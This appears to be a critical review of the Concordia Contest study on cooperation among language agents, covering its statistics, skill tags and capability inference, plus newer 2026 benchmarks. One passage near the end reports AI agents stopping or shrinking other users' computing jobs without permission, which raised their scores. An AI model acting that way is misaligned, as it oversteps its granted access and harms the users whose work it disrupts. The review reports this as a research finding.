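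The correlation of −0.95 is hard to take at face value. It would mean that one self-rating accounted for about 90% of the variation in rank, leaving very little for the agents' designs or luck to explain, even though the ranks change considerably with the scoring method. Smith and colleagues don't report how many teams answered the question. If only four did, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and the organisers looked at six skills, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a correlation by chance.

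Chance would be an unlikely explanation with all 20 answers, but the ratings could still be misleading. Teams rated their own skills after the contest, when a good result may have made them more confident. Five of the 25 teams didn't answer the survey, and skilled programmers may have had other advantages, such as more time or better equipment.

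## What the scores show about the agents' abilities

Even the top-ranked agent can be bad at the task, because a rank only compares agents with each other. Smith and colleagues also report the agents' actual scores. The average in the final test was 0.426 on the contest's scale from 0 to 1. Agents did fairly badly in most of the 14 held-out scenarios, but they averaged more than 0.5 in several and nearly 0.9 in one.

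The organisers give the average a standard error of only 0.005. This probably reflects the large number of runs, and it's a poor guide to how the agents would do in other scenarios. If the scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average of 14 of them would have a standard error of 0.2/√14, or about 0.05, ten times the reported figure. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that 14 scenarios cover only a small part of cooperation, and that text alone leaves out information such as non-verbal cues.

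Smith and colleagues also conclude that the agents have considerable room for improvement. There may be less room than the score of 0.426 suggests, because even a perfectly cooperative group often can't reach 1. In the invented apple sale, where the seller paid 1 coin and the buyer can resell for 4, a price of p gives the seller a normalised score of p/4 and the buyer (4 − p)/4. These average 0.5 at any price, so even two perfect negotiators couldn't average more. Without a deal, they would average 0.125. Smith and colleagues don't report what fully cooperative agents would have scored in the real scenarios, so it's unclear how far 0.426 is below that.

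### Why only five agents clearly beat the baseline

The organisers compared each submission with the rational agent using a beta regression, which suits scores between 0 and 1. The regression accounted for differences in scenario difficulty and measured differences in log-odds, which for a score s are ln(s / (1 − s)). For example, an increase of 0.2 in log-odds would raise a score of 0.426 to about 0.476.

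The regression gave a range of plausible differences between each agent and the rational agent. The whole range was above zero for only five agents. The other 20 were either clearly worse than the rational agent or too close to it to tell apart.

Fifteen agents nevertheless had higher Elo ratings than the rational agent. The two results are compatible because even a small lead ranks an agent above the baseline. The agent in 15th place led by three points, which corresponds to winning about 50.4% of comparisons. In the regression, at least ten of the 15 had leads too uncertain to count as clear.

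Elo ratings also don't depend on the size of each win. Suppose an agent scores 0.43 against the baseline's 0.42 in 12 scenarios, and 0.2 against 0.5 in the other two. It gains rating points because it wins most of the comparisons, even though its average score is lower than the baseline's. This doesn't seem to have happened often in the contest, since Smith and colleagues found that Elo ratings closely followed average scores.

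Luck is unlikely to explain all five successes. If every submission had been equal to the baseline, ranges this wide would have wrongly marked roughly one agent in 40 as better, which is less than one of the 25. But an unlucky set of runs by the rational agent could have made several submissions look better than they were.

### The skill labels

The organisers tagged the situations with the skills they expected agents to need. They did this while designing the contest, before seeing any submissions, so they couldn't choose tags to suit the results. They then used another beta regression to estimate how much each tag changed the scores, allowing the effect to differ between agents.

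Five tags were associated with clearly lower scores: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. Each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark works, since agents did worse where they needed cooperative skills.

That conclusion depends on being able to separate a skill from the situation it appears in. The paper's description of the five substrates gives these tags:

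| Tag | Reality Show | Pub Coordination | Haggling | Labor Collective Action | State Formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Calculation | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Negotiation | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Convention following | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Coordination | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Hidden information | – | Yes | – | – | – |
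| Social networks | – | Yes | – | – | – |

Every substrate except Haggling is labeled with persuasion. If agents scored higher in Haggling for any reason, the difference could therefore appear in a regression as an effect of persuasion. Haggling might be easier for a small language model, for example, because it has few players and a simple outcome, a price.

Comparing Haggling with State Formation seems to help, because both have the negotiation tag and only State Formation has the persuasion tag. But Haggling also has the calculation tag. If a is the general level of scores, and N, C and P are the effects of negotiation, calculation and persuasion, a simple additive model gives

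Haggling = a + N + C

State Formation = a + N + P

State Formation − Haggling = P − C

If State Formation scores were 15 points lower, persuasion might lower scores by 15 points, calculation might raise them by 15, or both effects might contribute. The other three substrates can't separate these explanations, because each adds at least one more unknown effect. The table has eight tags but only five different combinations of them. A Bayesian regression like the organisers' still produces an estimate for each tag, but where the data fit two explanations equally well, the estimate depends on the model's starting assumptions.

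The coordination effect has the same problem. Only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag, so the effect could equally come from unexpected pub closures or from the friends' relationships, which have their own tags in the same substrate. Only Reality Show has the convention-following tag, and the only substrate with the same other tags is Labor Collective Action. The estimated effect of following conventions would therefore be the difference between a game show scenario and a strike scenario.

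All of this assumes that every scenario in a substrate had the same tags. Smith and colleagues write that they tagged each substrate, but they also refer to "scenario tags", so the tags may have varied between scenarios. The results hint that they did. Coordination, hidden information and social networks always appear together in the table. If they had also done so in the data, a model with the same starting assumptions for every tag would have given them identical effects, but the organisers list only coordination among the skills associated with lower scores. Either some tags varied within Pub Coordination, or the organisers treated the three tags differently in their analysis. Variation would make the estimates more informative, but there can't have been much of it across 14 scenarios.

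A better test would change one demand on the agents at a time. The organisers could run the same haggling scene twice, once with a buyer who responds to good arguments and once with a buyer who follows a fixed schedule of offers. Any difference in scores between the two runs would be much easier to attribute to persuasion.

### Inferring hidden abilities

The organisers also wanted to know which abilities explained each agent's results, so they used Measurement Layouts. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues developed this method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) because a single failure can have many causes. An agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may have forgotten where the reward was, be bad at navigating, or not realise that an object still exists when it's out of sight. If the agent does well on difficult memory and navigation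 tasks, the last explanation becomes more likely.

To build a Measurement Layout, researchers write down what each task demands and how demands and abilities combine to produce a result. A computer then works backwards from the results to the abilities. Burden and colleagues tried this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents searched a 3D arena for rewards. Leaving out some adjustments, their model was

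chance of success ≈ σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If an agent's navigation exceeds what the task demands by 1, but its vision falls short by 1, its chance of success is about 0.73 × 0.27, or 20%. The model multiplies the two parts because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward.

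The demands on the Concordia agents were the tags, the substrate, and whether the agent was a resident or a visitor. Smith and colleagues found that the top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These profiles depend on the same tags as the regression. Every substrate except Haggling is tagged for persuasion, so an agent's estimated persuasion ability may be little more than its general performance on the other four, which would be high for the top agents. Burden and colleagues warn that the method needs tasks varied enough to rule out other explanations. They had 69 tasks with measured demands, such as the exact distance to a reward. The contest had 14 scenarios, and a tag was either present or absent, so the organisers couldn't measure how much resistance an agent could overcome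 when persuading someone.

They also made two choices that limit what the profiles can show. They kept only tags that went with lower scores, which ruled out finding that a supposed demand made scenarios easier. They published profiles only for agents whose scores the model predicted reasonably well, with a cut-off R² of 0.35 on test data. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For some agents, every model they tried scored below 0.

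Measurement Layouts predicted scores about as well as a simple linear regression. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, did better. All three generally beat guessing the average score, which Smith and colleagues interpret as evidence that the skill tags, substrates and roles capture something real. But a model could beat that baseline by learning which substrates had higher scores, even if all the skill tags were wrong.

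### Behaviour ratings from a language model

The organisers also had a language model read the agents' code and logs. It judged whether each agent had followed its intended strategy, wrote a short description of how the agent negotiated, and rated ten traits, including fairness, empathy and aggressiveness, from 1 to 5. The common failures Smith and colleagues identified from this material were getting distracted, making selfish decisions and losing track of goals. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns.

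The model's ratings are weak evidence about why some agents succeeded. The logs can include how an episode ended, so the model may have rated an agent as fair or consistent partly because it got a good result. Smith and colleagues don't compare the ratings with human judgements. The published summaries are rather generous. One agent, playing a fruit trader called Ivy Mossheart, failed to reach a deal, but the model still credited it with "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". Both traders would have gained from most reasonable deals, so a score based on returns would be less favourable. The ratings are more believable on agents losing track of their goals and behaving inconsistently, because contestants independently reported that their agents often didn't do what they said they would.

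### Why the scores were low

Smith and colleagues conclude that language agents have significant gaps in their ability to cooperate. Among the study's limitations, they acknowledge that the scores may also be low because teams overfitted their agents to the practice scenarios or because the language model was too weak.

Several contestants reported much higher scores in development than in the final test, which is consistent with overfitting. But the final test included uncooperative partners, who were absent from the practice scenarios, so it may have been harder. Comparing the rational agent's scores in the two phases could help separate these explanations. Harder scenarios would have lowered its scores too, while overfitting should have lowered scores most for the teams that tuned their agents most closely to the leaderboard. Smith and colleagues don't publish the scores from the two phases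 side by side.

Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation. The rational agent, which contestants hadn't tuned, presumably also scored near 0.426, since its Elo rating was middling and ratings closely followed average scores. The earlier Melting Pot contest gave teams more protection against overfitting through a ten-day practice round, which the Concordia Contest lacked. Trivedi and colleagues ran that round on 12 of the hidden scenarios, and teams could adjust their agents after seeing the scores.

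If the 9-billion-parameter model was the main problem, the same scaffolds should do much better with a stronger one. Some of the failures fit this explanation, especially the occasional meaningless output. Some contestants compared smaller and larger Gemma models during development, which could have partly tested it, but Smith and colleagues don't report the results.

If the gap in cooperation is real, it would persist with better models. Agents that could easily do a task alone would still do it badly when they had to take others into account.

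The most direct test would be to run the contest again with a newer model. The organisers have made the scenarios and the submitted agents' code available, but nobody appears to have published a rerun by early December 2026. A rerun could follow the example of Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who took an existing benchmark based on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and applied the identical protocol to four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three styles of prompt and four mixtures of players.

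### Evidence from newer models

Other studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference. In *Agent Island*, 49 models played 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. GPT-5.5 finished far ahead, with an estimated skill of 5.64 against 3.10 for the runner-up, GPT-5.2. But each game has a single winner, so a high rating may reflect well-timed betrayal as much as cooperation.

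*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in a survival game where some tasks require several agents to act together or in quick succession. On the easy setting, Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as the contest's model, earned 0.8% of the maximum reward, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18.1%. A contest built around a small model could therefore greatly underestimate what agents can do.

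General ability didn't guarantee coordination, though. On the hard setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the rewards for ordinary tasks, the second-highest figure, but only 4.2% of those for coordination. A much smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, coordinated better. Tessera and colleagues also found that mixing different models in a team improved ordinary progress but lowered coordination, which suggests that agents may have trouble working with strangers. Unlike the contest, the game gives agents little reason to work against each other, so the low coordination scores mostly reflect failures to coordinate rather than conflicts of interest.

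*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers a closer parallel to mixed-motive situations. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where several people share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs each person had a separate agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone. The coordinator runs show how well a model can do the work when it doesn't have to deal with other agents, a comparison the contest lacked.

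With the shared computing budget, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, and a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. As teams grew from four members to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%.

The same models did much better alone, which supports the idea of a real gap in cooperation. But some of the failures were easy to fix. In the clinic, patients' agents often offered an alternative instead of moving a routine appointment to make room for an urgent one. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without those instructions. Scaffolds can evidently still matter a great deal with a strong model.

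In another environment, personal assistants placed group orders for food or lodging. One user's special request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. Similarly, a Concordia agent would have looked uncooperative if its memory search had missed an earlier promise.

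Higher scores didn't always mean better cooperation. In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

Capable models may also choose not to cooperate. Emanuel Tewolde, a Concordia Contest participant, later helped test six models on the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six consistently betrayed their partners in single-round games with no further rules. Most of the models' explanations referred to their own payoffs, so they seem to have understood the games.

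The same models cooperated more when the rules made it worthwhile. Cooperation rose most when players could delegate their decisions to a mediator or sign contracts that included payments between them. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners changed each round. A stronger model in the contest might therefore have scored better at haggling and still betrayed strangers in the Reality Show, where a low rate of cooperation would reflect the incentives more than a lack of skill.

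Using one model for every agent may have affected the scores. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents each chose between two roads after getting a tip about which to take. When the tip came with a warning that others might follow it, nearly all the agents took the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Thinking alike can help agents when they want to choose the same pub, but it hurts them in Chicken, where only one driver should swerve.

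A small difference between agents can be enough to break the deadlock. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested the effect of adding numbers to the prompts of agents in groups of nine. When each agent had a different number, groups running the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs, compared with 6.00 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, while a third model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition. The Concordia agents had different memories and personalities, which may have helped them similarly.
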